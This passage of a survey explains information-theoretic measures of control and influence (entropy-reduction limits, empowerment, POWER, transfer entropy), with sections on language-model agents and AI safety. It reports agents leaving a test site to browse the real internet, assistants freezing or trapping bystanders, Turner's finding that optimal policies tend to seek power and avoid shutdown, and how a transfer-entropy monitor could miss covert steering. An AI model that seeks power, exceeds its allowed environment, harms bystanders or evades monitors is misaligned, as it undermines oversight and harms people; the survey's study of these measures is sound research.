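On the ring, a fixed shift only rotates the distribution, and a random shift can only add uncertainty, so B is zero. The perfect agent removes 4 bits of entropy with 4 bits of information, so the theorem holds with equality (4 = 0 + 4). It also holds with equality for an agent that sees only which half of the ring the marble is in and shifts it by 8 if it is in the second half. That agent has 1 bit of information and reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 3.

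An agent can also waste information. Suppose it sees the marble's slot and always shifts the marble by that slot's number, so a marble in slot 5 goes to slot 10. The marble ends up in one of the eight even-numbered slots, so the entropy falls by only 1 bit even though the agent has 4 bits of information. The other 3 bits are the mutual information between the shift and the final slot, since the shift determines the final slot. Touchette and Lloyd show that, if every action changes entropy by the same amount, an agent reaches the limit exactly when its action gives no information about the final state.

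They find the same kind of waste in a simple controller that measures a system's distance from a target and moves it back by the measured amount. Suppose the distance and the sensor's error both follow bell curves, and the distance has three times the variance of the error. The reading then carries 1 bit of information about the distance. But moving by the full reading leaves the system off target by the sensor's error, so the entropy falls by only 0.79 bits. Moving by three quarters of the reading lowers it by the full 1 bit.

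For some systems B is negative, because every available action increases the uncertainty. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by a factor of 2^λ at each step. If no action makes that factor smaller, a controller needs at least λ bits of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes similar limits for controllers that act repeatedly and for cells, where the number of signalling events limits how well a cell can control random variation in its molecules.

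In the 1950s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby arrived at a related principle, the law of requisite variety. In the simplest case, a regulator faces d possible disturbances and has r possible responses, and no single response gives two disturbances the same outcome. The regulator then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below d/r. On the ring, an agent with only four shifts must leave at least four possible final slots. Shifts of 0, 4, 8 and 12 achieve this minimum by bringing every marble into slots 0 to 3.

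Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives the same answer, because a choice among four shifts can carry at most 2 bits of information about where the marble starts. The theorem also explains why variety isn't enough. The random agent has all sixteen shifts available, but its choice among them doesn't depend on where the marble is.

### Inferring what an agent knows

We can also use the theorem in reverse. If a system reduces entropy by more than B, then its actions must carry information about the starting state, and we can calculate a minimum for that information without looking inside the system. This interests people who want to know when success at a task implies that an agent has some internal model of the world.

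*Proof Explained* works through a game in which a computer picks a string of five binary digits and a player enters one too. If the two strings match, the output is 00000; otherwise the output is the computer's string. Here B is 1 bit. If the computer is equally likely to pick 00000 or 11111, a blind player achieves this by always entering 11111.

Now suppose a player sees the first four digits and always guesses that the fifth is a 1. When all 32 strings are equally likely, the entropy falls by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. This means that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information, although it actually has 4. A different starting distribution gives a tighter bound. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 0, which proves that it has at least 3 bits.

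The result is stronger if a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. Guessing is then harmful unless the player knows the string, so B is zero, and the fall from 4 bits to 0 proves that the player has the full 4 bits.

That game also shows why B has to cover every starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability. A player who sees the string reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0, using 1 bit of information. A blind player can do no better than guess one of the two, which raises the entropy to about 3.5 bits. Seeing the string therefore improves the result by about 3.5 bits, using only 1 bit of information. The theorem still holds because B is zero, the reduction a blind player achieves when the computer always picks the same string.

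One limitation of the theorem is that low entropy is rarely the goal. An agent that always puts the marble in slot 7 removes 4 bits of entropy, the same as one that always puts it in slot 0. If the goal is slot 0 and the marble always starts in slot 7, moving it to slot 0 fully achieves the goal but removes no entropy. Some goals need high entropy. A card shuffler should make every order equally likely, and a poker player who does the same thing every time is easy to beat. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control takes more than limiting entropy, though they consider the ability to limit it a prerequisite.

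Other work relates information directly to the controller's goal. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) analyses how information limits a controller's reduction in expected cost relative to the best blind strategy. *On the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum rate at which a controller must gather information to hold a noisy system in a chosen steady state.

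The other limitation is that B may be large because of actions that don't help the agent reach its target. Suppose we add a button to the ring that moves the marble to slot 8 from any slot. A blind agent can now remove 4 bits of entropy by pressing it, so B is 4. The theorem no longer shows that the perfect agent knows anything about the marble, even though the button is useless for reaching slot 0 and the agent never presses it.

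### Steering towards a goal distribution

In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail extended the theorem to goals. The easiest extension keeps the original proof and replaces the fall in entropy with a rise in KL divergence from some reference distribution. This version covers Wentworth's bits of optimization, with a corresponding change to B. But it still only measures movement away from the reference distribution, and people usually want to move the world towards a particular goal.

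The main result therefore uses a goal distribution G over outcomes. An agent's loss is the KL divergence of G from the outcomes it brings about, calculated for each starting state and then averaged. The loss is zero only if the agent matches the goal from every starting state. By the theorem, an agent's loss can be lower than the best blind policy's by at most I(X;A) plus a correction term that vanishes when the agent's loss is zero.

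When the agent matches the goal exactly, the result follows from the loss of bits over a distance. A blind agent can use each action as often as the sighted agent does overall, without looking at the state. From any given state, the divergence between the two agents' outcomes is at most the divergence between their choices of action, which averages I(X;A) over the states. The sighted agent's outcomes are exactly the goal, so the blind agent's loss is at most I(X;A). The best blind policy loses no more than that, so the sighted agent must have at least as many bits of information as the best blind policy has bits of loss.

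On the ring, the best blind policy is to shift at random. This reaches slot 0 with probability 1/16 from every start, a loss of 4 bits, so the perfect agent needs at least 4 bits of information. Adding the button doesn't change this, because slot 8 is not the goal and pressing the button never helps.

In one of the fellow's examples, it rains half the time, and someone has to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it isn't. The person can also stay at home, which counts as a failure. Staying at home always gives the same result, so this blind policy removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather, and B is 1. Someone who makes the right choice 99% of the time removes only 0.92 bits, so the original theorem can't show that this person has looked outside. The new theorem can, because the best blind policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella,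 which has a loss of 1 bit.

The same example shows why the theorem needs its correction term. If the person makes the wrong umbrella decision the other 1% of the time, the loss is 0.01 bits, about 0.99 bits less than the best blind policy's. But the person's decisions carry only 0.92 bits of information about the weather, so the inequality would be false without the correction.

Suppose a service has four equally likely faults and four repairs, each of which fixes a different fault. The best blind policy picks a repair at random and has a loss of 2 bits, so a technician who always picks the right repair needs at least 2 bits of information about the fault. The original theorem requires only 0.42 bits, because it also counts entropy that a blind policy removes by failing reliably. If the first fault never occurs, always trying the first repair leaves the service broken every time, which removes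 log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of entropy.

The best blind loss is also easier to calculate than B, which involves every possible starting distribution. The fellow calculates it with a known algorithm that starts with all actions equally likely and repeatedly shifts probability towards those that help produce the goal. The remaining error has a guaranteed limit.

The loss is a harsh standard, however. A blind agent that never moves the marble succeeds one time in sixteen, as often as the random agent, but its loss is infinite because it has no chance of reaching the goal from fifteen of the starting slots.

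All these results concern information about the *state* of the world. An agent also needs to know what its actions do, because seeing the marble in slot 13 doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which way a shift moves it. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure this kind of information in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*. For an environment with n states and m actions, they assume that all possible rules for how actions change the state are equally likely beforehand. Seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some goal then gives exactly n log m bits about the environment.

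With sixteen states and sixteen actions, this is 64 bits, the same as the perfect agent's score when Yudkowsky's measure counts plans. The two agree because, under that assumption, each of the 16¹⁶ plans is equally likely to be the best one.

### What one observed bit can unlock

Wentworth once conjectured that observing one more bit of the environment lets an agent perform at most one more bit of optimization. To make this precise, Wentworth imagined giving the agent a randomly chosen goal, such as "put the marble in slot 11". The agent then observes something about the environment and acts. The number of bits of optimization is the maximum number of bits of information that the outcome can provide about the agent's goal. The problem is equivalent to sending a message through a noisy channel when the sender can see the noise but the receiver can't.

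The simplest case uses XOR, the logical operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The outcome is the XOR of the agent's action and a random bit. If the agent can't see the random bit, the outcome is a fair coin toss whatever it does, so it performs 0 bits of optimization. If it can see the bit, it can choose the outcome, so it can perform 1 bit of optimization. Similarly, with the ring, the agent has no influence over which of the sixteen slots the marble ends up in without looking, but after observing 4 bits it can put the marble in any of them.

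The conjecture is false, however. Suppose the environment contains a random 50-bit password, and the agent enters a guess together with a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the message becomes the outcome. Otherwise the outcome is all zeros. An agent that can't see the password guesses it with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. An agent that has seen the password gets a million bits through, so observing 50 bits has added a million bits of optimization.

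Observing a single bit can also add more than one bit of optimization. Suppose an agent enters a 100-bit number, which becomes the outcome only if its last digit matches a hidden bit. An agent that can see the hidden bit has to match it but can choose the other 99 digits freely. An agent that can't see it fails half the time, so it averages about 50 bits of optimization. Wentworth came to expect that observing one bit can at most roughly double the total, plus a small amount to cover cases like XOR, where the total starts at zero. Another participant in the discussion saw no reason for such a limit.

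The password example seems to contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who allow only one extra bit of entropy reduction per bit of information. Suppose the right password lets the agent overwrite a million random bits with a fixed message, and a wrong one changes nothing. An agent that has seen the password removes a million bits of entropy with 50 bits of information.

But B covers every starting distribution, including those in which the password is always the same. A blind agent that always enters that password also removes a million bits, so B is a million and the theorem's limit is a million and fifty. Wentworth's conjecture compares a sighted agent with a blind one from the *same starting distribution*, and the theorem does not limit how much better the sighted agent does in that comparison.

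The two results also measure different things. An agent that always writes the same message removes a million bits of entropy, but in Wentworth's sense it performs 0 bits of optimization, because it would write that message whatever its goal.

One commenter thought the password example was artificial because the world doesn't generally work like a lock. Another replied that small amounts of knowledge often have large effects. For instance, Maxwell's equations make electronics possible. The Haber process makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and knowing the right catalyst for it lets people produce huge quantities of food and explosives.

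Another reply was that these are facts about the laws of nature, not about the current state of the world. To run the Haber process, a chemist also has to know that each tank contains the right gas at the right purity, and has to know more of these facts as output grows. The distinction is useful, but the conjecture still fails because a password is a fact about the current state of the world, and real locks and bank accounts work much like the one in the example.

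## Empowerment: how much an agent could influence

In Wentworth's conjecture, the number of bits measured how freely an agent could choose the outcome if someone gave it a goal. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire had already proposed a similar measure for animals and robots. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), define an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity from its actions to what its sensors later read:

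empowerment = max I(A;S), over all distributions p(a) of the actions

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S is the sensor reading after the last of them. Empowerment is the largest number of bits the agent could send through the world to its future self by choosing A and later reading S.

Like any channel capacity, empowerment depends on what Klyubin and colleagues call "what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does". An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has 0 bits of empowerment, and one that can reliably bring about either of two readings has 1 bit. Effects that the agent never perceives don't count. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any result, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices it.

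Empowerment was proposed as a goal that would suit any animal or robot. The idea is that an agent with nothing better to do should keep its options open. Sugar lets a bacterium reach more places where it can live, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. In the board game Othello, strategy improved when players realised the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them.

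On the ring, suppose the agent's sensor will read the final slot. Its empowerment is then 4 bits if it sees the marble before it acts and 0 if it doesn't, the same values as on Wentworth's measure. With the magnet under slot 0, no shift makes any difference, so the empowerment is 0 even though the marble reaches the goal every time. Empowerment therefore distinguishes the perfect agent from the magnet, but not from an agent that acts at random even though it could look.

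The definition covers only sequences that the agent fixes in advance, so it can greatly understate the agent's influence. Suppose the agent has two turns and sees the marble only after the first. No fixed pair of shifts affects where the marble is likely to end up, so the agent's two-step empowerment is 0. But the agent could wait for one turn, see where the marble is, and then move it to any slot. Anyone who treats a low score as evidence that a system is harmless should therefore calculate the capacity over policies, which can respond to what the agent sees. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) notes that policies can be substituted for fixed sequences in this way.

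### Counting reachable outcomes

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, illustrates this with an agent on an endless square grid. Each turn, the agent can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions, and its sensor reads its position. It could be in any of 5 squares after one step, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and any of 13 after two steps, which gives log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. The number of possible squares after n steps is 2n² + 2n + 1.

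In a corner, walls block two of the four directions, so the agent can reach only 3 squares in one step and 6 in two. Its two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, about 1.1 bits less than in the open.

Objects can also add to empowerment. In five steps on the open grid, the agent can reach 61 squares, which is 5.93 bits. A box that it can't move gets in the way and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that it can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. If the sensor doesn't register the pushable box, empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever the agent starts.

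Klyubin and colleagues also mapped a maze of 100 squares. Over ten steps, empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, so the agent could reach about 23 squares from the worst starting point and 85 from the best. The squares with the highest empowerment were mostly those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. Average distance would be a simpler way to find them, but they point out that it would be little help if the maze contained a predator. Empowerment falls to zero once the predator has eaten the agent, without an added rule about predators, because every action then has the same effect.

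*Empowerment* used the measure to evolve sensors. The agent moved on a grid with a signal source at the centre, and its sensor reported which of up to 20 nearby squares had the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered the layout of those squares and kept the layouts that gave the highest empowerment over four steps. For an agent that started at the source, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits, the most that 20 possible readings allow. For an agent that started 20 squares away both horizontally and vertically, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits. Sensors that evolved near the source roughly measured the agent's position relative to it, while those that evolved far away measured the direction of the source.

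These studies show that, in small artificial worlds, empowerment picks out places and sensors that seem sensible to people. The papers also propose a larger hypothesis, that something like empowerment guides real animals and speeds up their evolution, but the experiments did not test it.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When actions have uncertain results, counting outcomes is not enough, and one has to find the distribution of actions that gets the most information through. The usual method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, set out for this purpose:

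1. Give every action, or every sequence of actions, the same probability p(a).
2. Calculate the overall distribution of outcomes, p(s) = Σ p(a)p(s|a).
3. For each action, calculate d(a), the KL divergence of that action's outcomes from the overall distribution.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average Σ p(a)d(a) stops changing. This average is the mutual information between action and outcome, and its final value is the empowerment.

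Each round shifts probability towards actions with more distinctive results. Suppose an agent can leave a lamp off or press a faulty switch that turns it on half the time. If both actions are equally likely, the lamp comes on a quarter of the time. Leaving it off has a d of log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits and pressing the switch has a d of 0.208 bits, so the average is 0.311 bits. Step 4 changes the probabilities to 0.54 for leaving it off and 0.46 for pressing the switch, which raises the average to 0.317 bits. Further rounds approach probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, where both actions have a d of 0.322 bits, which is the agent's empowerment.

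If each action always leads to the same state, one round is enough. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If all the actions are equally likely, the mutual information between action and outcome is only 0.08 bits, which would mean the agent had almost no influence. The first round raises the last action's probability from 1/100 to 1/2, which gives the correct empowerment of 1 bit.

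The gap can widen over longer sequences. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can always bring about two distinct outcomes, but most of its long sequences end in a trap. Over five steps, giving every sequence equal probability yields about 0.19 bits, while empowerment is still 1 bit. A measure of ability should count the way around the trap as an option, even if an agent acting at random would rarely find it.

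### Continuous and very large systems

The algorithm needs much more computation as the sequences get longer. With five possible moves, there are 25 two-step sequences but nearly 10 million ten-step ones, and in Jung and colleagues' version the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences.

In a continuous system, such as a swinging pole, the outcomes can't be listed, so Jung and colleagues estimate d(a) by drawing random samples of what each action leads to and averaging log₂(p(s|a)/p(s)) over them. If the probabilities are unknown, they fit a statistical model to the agent's experience to predict the next state with a margin of error. For longer sequences, they feed each prediction back into the model as if it were certain, which does little harm over the three to five steps they consider.

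Measuring empowerment in a continuous system requires some noise. Without it, every action would lead to a slightly different state, and empowerment would always be at its maximum. The noise determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different, so the number of bits depends partly on the resolution the researcher chooses.

An agent can achieve the useful goal of balancing a pole by choosing whatever increases its empowerment, because a fallen pole leaves it few options. Jung and colleagues also calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares and found values from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. Empowerment was generally high in the centre and low in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination, because pick-ups and drop-offs gave the taxi extra ways to change the situation.

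The taxi ended up with sensible priorities because passengers were the only other thing it could affect. Csaky proves that an agent that maximizes empowerment may instead choose an irrelevant object with many settings and never find out the facts its task depends on. (The same draft also covers the trade-off between an agent's influence on the world and the world's influence on the agent.)

### Estimates for language-model agents

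An agent that browses the web or uses software tools reads and writes text, and the same situation can be worded in many ways. Counting each wording as a separate state gives badly wrong estimates of empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method that avoids this problem. A neural network turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. EELMA then learns to distinguish what the agent observed later from observations in other runs, once with the agent's action as an input and once without it. The more the action improves this ability, the more information it must carry about the future.

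EELMA estimates *effective* empowerment, the mutual information between action and later state when the agent follows its own policy. It isn't a capacity, because it doesn't take a maximum over actions. On the ring, the perfect agent always uses the same shift from a given slot, so its action adds no information beyond the starting slot, and its effective empowerment is 0 bits. The random agent's is 4 bits. The perfect agent would also score 4 bits if its target slot were different in each game. The paper's tests similarly gave agents many different goals.

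In two text games, a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the researchers could calculate effective empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates ranked situations in nearly the same order as the calculated values, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. Agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The researchers also used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to calculate the highest possible value, and the gap between the agents' values and this maximum grew as the games became more complicated.

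Results were more mixed in realistic settings. Song and colleagues ran four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, on a benchmark of web tasks. In three of its four areas, effective empowerment rose with reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The two were unrelated on the shopping tasks, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. Across all four areas, the correlation was only 0.39. One model's score on the Reddit tasks was too high because it left the test site and browsed the real internet in 40% of its runs.

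A customer-service test had a similar problem. In its airline tasks, larger models had higher effective empowerment and did better. In its retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, smaller models had higher effective empowerment. They invented many kinds of invalid commands and received many kinds of error message, which counted as influence because each action led to a different response. As with the random agent's 4 bits, effective empowerment counts distinct consequences whether or not they are useful.

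Empowerment may be more useful for spotting when an agent gains access to something. In one test, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (The true value can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from approximation error.) The researchers suggest that a monitor could catch such steps without a predefined list of them. That is plausible, but they tested only one kind of event, on a site they had altered to include it, and the agent had no reason to hide what it was doing.

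### Assistants that empower people

A machine could also try to raise someone else's empowerment. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), cites experiments in which agents that maximized a human player's empowerment were helpful, while agents that minimized it behaved like adversaries. This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't need to know, or even guess, what the person wants.

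*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea to writing code. If a language model can predict the next stretch of text with 90% confidence, the person who types it makes a choice worth only about 0.15 bits. The assistant should write that stretch and stop where the text becomes hard to predict, because the person has a real decision to make there. For training, the method takes the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. Under certain assumptions, this amounts to calculating an approximate upper limit on the continuation's empowerment.

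Such help may leave other people with less influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to raise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They tested each type of assistant on 100 random layouts, and the table gives the share in which the bystander was disempowered.

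| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the paper's definition, any fall in a bystander's empowerment counts as disempowerment, however small. An assistant that affected bystanders by chance would therefore disempower about half of them, so the figures near 50% are hard to interpret. The 96% figure is much clearer. Assistants that inferred the user's goal kept freezing the bystander when the two people were close together. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. When the other assistants calculated the user's empowerment, they assumed that the bystander moves at random, so they had already allowed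 for such movements and had less reason to stop them.

The assistants harmed bystanders in other ways too. One assistant pushed boxes towards the square the bystander was trying to reach. It couldn't pull them back, so it stood on that square for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

One remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where helping the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum also weights both people equally, and Yang and colleagues know of no correct way to set the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would have to know what actions each of them can take.

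### A limit on empowerment

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, considered the opposite approach of penalizing an AI system for its own empowerment. People might not want a cleaning robot to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't intend to spill any. A penalty on empowerment would discourage the robot from getting into a position where it could do a lot of damage.

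The authors explain why this would not quite work. Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts the power to a million homes. It has two options, so its empowerment is 1 bit, the same as for a switch that controls one lamp. An agent that could switch twenty lamps separately would have 20 bits. Empowerment measures how finely an agent can choose between outcomes, and takes no account of how different those outcomes are. (Limits on KL divergence have the same weakness.)

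The measure can also greatly overstate an agent's influence. If someone nearby keeps a notebook of everything the agent does, every sequence of actions leaves a different record, so the agent has maximum empowerment even if nobody reads the notebook. Leaving the notebook out of the measured outcome would fix this case, but someone has to judge that it doesn't matter. Similarly, an assistant that tries to empower a person could raise that person's score by keeping a detailed log of their movements.

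Penalizing empowerment can also have perverse effects. An agent that could break a vase has 1 bit of influence over it, and can remove that bit by breaking the vase now. Amodei and colleagues still thought empowerment was a promising start, because its simple formula captures a very general notion of influence, and suggested looking for variants that measure impact better.

A limit well below 1 bit would be more meaningful. If an agent's empowerment over the state of the world is 0.01 bits, its choice of action can't change the probability of any event by more than about 12 percentage points. At zero, its choices make no difference to the world. But hardly any useful system would meet such a limit, since an assistant that can reliably answer yes or no to a single question already has 1 bit.

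### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues' POWER replaces the number of options with what they are worth. In the simplest case, where the agent acts once, it is

POWER = average over reward functions R of the highest expected reward the agent could get under R

The full definition also covers longer periods and discounts later rewards. On the ring, suppose each slot's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that sees the marble can always choose the best of the sixteen slots, for an average reward of 16/17, or about 0.94. A blind agent averages 0.5, and so does any agent when the magnet is in place.

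Extra options soon add little to POWER. If the ring had a million slots, the sighted agent's POWER would rise only from 0.94 to almost 1, while its empowerment would rise from 4 bits to about 20. POWER's small rise seems reasonable for a measure of how well an agent could do, since someone with sixteen good job offers gains little from a thousand more.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses the measure to prove that optimal policies tend to seek POWER under certain conditions, in particular when the agent can be shut down or destroyed, because most reward functions then make it worthwhile to avoid that. The thesis leaves open when such policies also disempower others.

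POWER can distinguish the power button from the lamp switch, but the size of the difference depends on the choice of reward functions, even when the physical facts are the same. Suppose the reward is plus or minus 1 for each of the million homes that have power, with the same sign for every home and both signs equally likely. Without the button, the average reward is 0. With it, the agent can cut the power when the sign is negative, which raises the average to 500,000. A switch for one lamp adds 0.5 in the same way, so the button adds a million times as much. But if each home's sign is chosen independently, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the button adds only about 400, or 800 times as much as the lamp switch.

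Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also base their measure on goals but keep the units in bits. They object that channel capacity has no clear connection with the ability to attain goals, which they see as a central part of power. For them, a goal is a set of states that would satisfy a person, and the person's power is

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

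where C(g) is the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced if it takes a long time. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 and gives extra weight to reliability; the authors favour 2. Someone who can be certain of attaining either of two goals has 1 bit of power. Someone with an even chance at each of four goals has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The probabilities come from a model of what the person would do to pursue each goal, including mistakes. A locked safe therefore adds very little to the power of someone who doesn't know the combination. Someone who does know it, calculating that person's empowerment in the usual way, would count the contents as within reach. For a single decision, this measure would be at least as large as empowerment if people were perfectly rational, each final outcome were one goal, and ζ were 1.

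Heitzig and Potham also propose a way to combine several people's power, which is relevant to the problem of bystanders. They add up 2^(−ξ × power) over everyone, where ξ is a positive number, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum. With ξ = 1, two people with 4 bits each have a combined power of 3 bits. If one of them falls to 2 bits, their combined power is below 2 bits however powerful the other becomes. An AI system that maximizes combined power therefore can't make up for one person's serious loss with another's gain, as it could if it maximized a simple sum of everyone's power.

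The score still depends heavily on the set of goals. Suppose there is one goal for each slot on the ring, plus one that the starting position already satisfies, since Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy some goal. With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, an agent that sees the marble has 4.09 bits and a blind agent has 0.09. If every possible set of slots is a goal, such as "any even-numbered slot", the sighted agent has 16 bits, but the blind agent has 14.1 because many of these goals are easy to attain by luck. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive a suitable set of goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. Nobody would then have to find out what each person wants, but each person's score would depend on which goals the model treats as possible.

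## Transfer entropy and directed information: how much influence takes place

Unlike empowerment, which describes what an agent could do, transfer entropy describes what happens when a system runs. It measures how much one process's past helps to predict another process's next state when the second process's own past is already known. The physicist Thomas Schreiber proposed it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) as a way to find out which of two interacting processes drives the other.

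Mutual information is a poor guide to this because it is the same in both directions. Comparing one process with the other's earlier state gives it a direction, but two processes can also share information because they have a common history or respond to the same outside signal. Schreiber's solution was to condition on the receiving process's past. In the simplest version, which looks back one step, the transfer entropy from Y to X is

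T(Y→X) = H(X′|X) − H(X′|X,Y) = I(X′;Y|X)

where X and Y are the present states and X′ is X's next state. The first term is the uncertainty about X′ for someone who knows X, and the second is what remains for someone who also knows Y.

Suppose a source tosses a fair coin every second, and a follower shows the result of the previous toss. The follower's present value doesn't help predict its next one, but the source's present value determines it, so the transfer entropy from source to follower is 1 bit. In the other direction it is 0, because the follower's values don't help predict the next toss. If the follower makes a mistake one time in ten, the transfer entropy from source to follower falls to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

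Now suppose the source repeats the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 instead of tossing a coin. If we look back one step, the transfer entropy from source to follower is still 1 bit. But it is also 1 bit from follower to source, although the follower has no effect on the source. When the source shows 0, its next value could be 0 or 1. The follower's current value is the source's previous value, so we can use it to predict which comes next. If we look back two steps instead, both transfer entropies drop to 0 even though the follower still copies the source, because each process's own past now predicts it perfectly.

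### Estimating it from data

Researchers usually have to estimate the probabilities from a record of both processes. The simplest method is to sort the values into bins and count how often each combination of X′, X and Y occurs, but this can take a lot of data. Even the ring of sixteen slots has 16³ = 4,096 conceivable combinations of starting slot, shift and final slot. If most combinations occur once or never, the source will look informative by chance. Researchers commonly correct for this by shuffling the source's values in time, which destroys any real link, and subtracting the transfer entropy they still measure from the original estimate. For real data, Schreiber preferred to count how often all three values came within a chosen distance of their values at a given moment, rather than use fixed bins.

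He first tested the measure on a simulated lattice of 100 chaotic units, each influenced only by its neighbour on one side. He reduced each unit's state to 0 or 1 and found that transfer entropy grew with the square of the coupling strength in the direction of influence and was zero in the opposite direction. Mutual information with a one-step delay was zero in both directions, so it did not detect the coupling.

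Schreiber also analysed the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping person with sleep apnea. The delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but the transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath. This fits the patient's breathing pattern, which came in bursts that seemed to start when the heart rate crossed a threshold. Schreiber cautioned that both signals might be responding to a common trigger. One can also condition on a common cause, but only if one has identified and measured it.

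An older method, Granger causality, works in a similar way. It predicts a process from its own past, usually by linear regression, then adds the other process's past and checks how much the error shrinks. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves that the two measures are the same, up to a factor of 2, when all the variables jointly follow bell curves. The transfer entropy in bits is then

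½ log₂ (error variance without the source ÷ error variance with it)

so a source that cuts the variance to a quarter transfers 1 bit. Granger causality has the practical advantage of a standard significance test. Transfer entropy can also detect links that a linear regression would miss.

### Why the perfect agent scores zero

On the ring, the transfer entropy from the agent's action to the marble is H(final slot | start) − H(final slot | start, shift), and the second term is always zero. The score falls as the agent gets better at its task. As with effective empowerment, the random agent scores 4 bits and the perfect agent scores 0, because the perfect agent's final slot is certain before it acts. An agent that reaches slot 0 half the time, and otherwise leaves the marble in any other slot with equal probability, scores 2.95 bits.

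This is a serious problem for detecting control. If an AI system steered an outcome perfectly through a route nobody had approved, the transfer entropy along that route could be zero.

The failure doesn't require perfect control. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derive its size for linear systems. They compare Granger causality with a response measure, which is how strongly the receiver would react at the next step to a typical fluctuation in the source, relative to the receiver's noise. With one source and one receiver,

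Granger causality = response × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between source and receiver. A correlation of 0.9 hides 81% of the response, and a perfect correlation hides all of it. Dividing by 1 − ρ² recovers the response if the correlation is moderate, but the correction becomes unreliable as ρ approaches 1. On the ring, where the perfect agent's shift follows exactly from the start, there is nothing to recover.

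Cattafesta and colleagues compared Granger causality with a response measure in brain scans of ten people at rest, covering 80 brain regions. Granger causality was 39.4% lower than the response measure when they conditioned only on the receiving region, and 73.0% lower when they also conditioned on all the other regions. Conditioning on more variables helps rule out common causes, but it also removes more of the source's real effect. The response measure comes from a linear model fitted to the same scans, so these percentages compare two calculations and don't measure the error in estimating how strongly brain regions affect each other.

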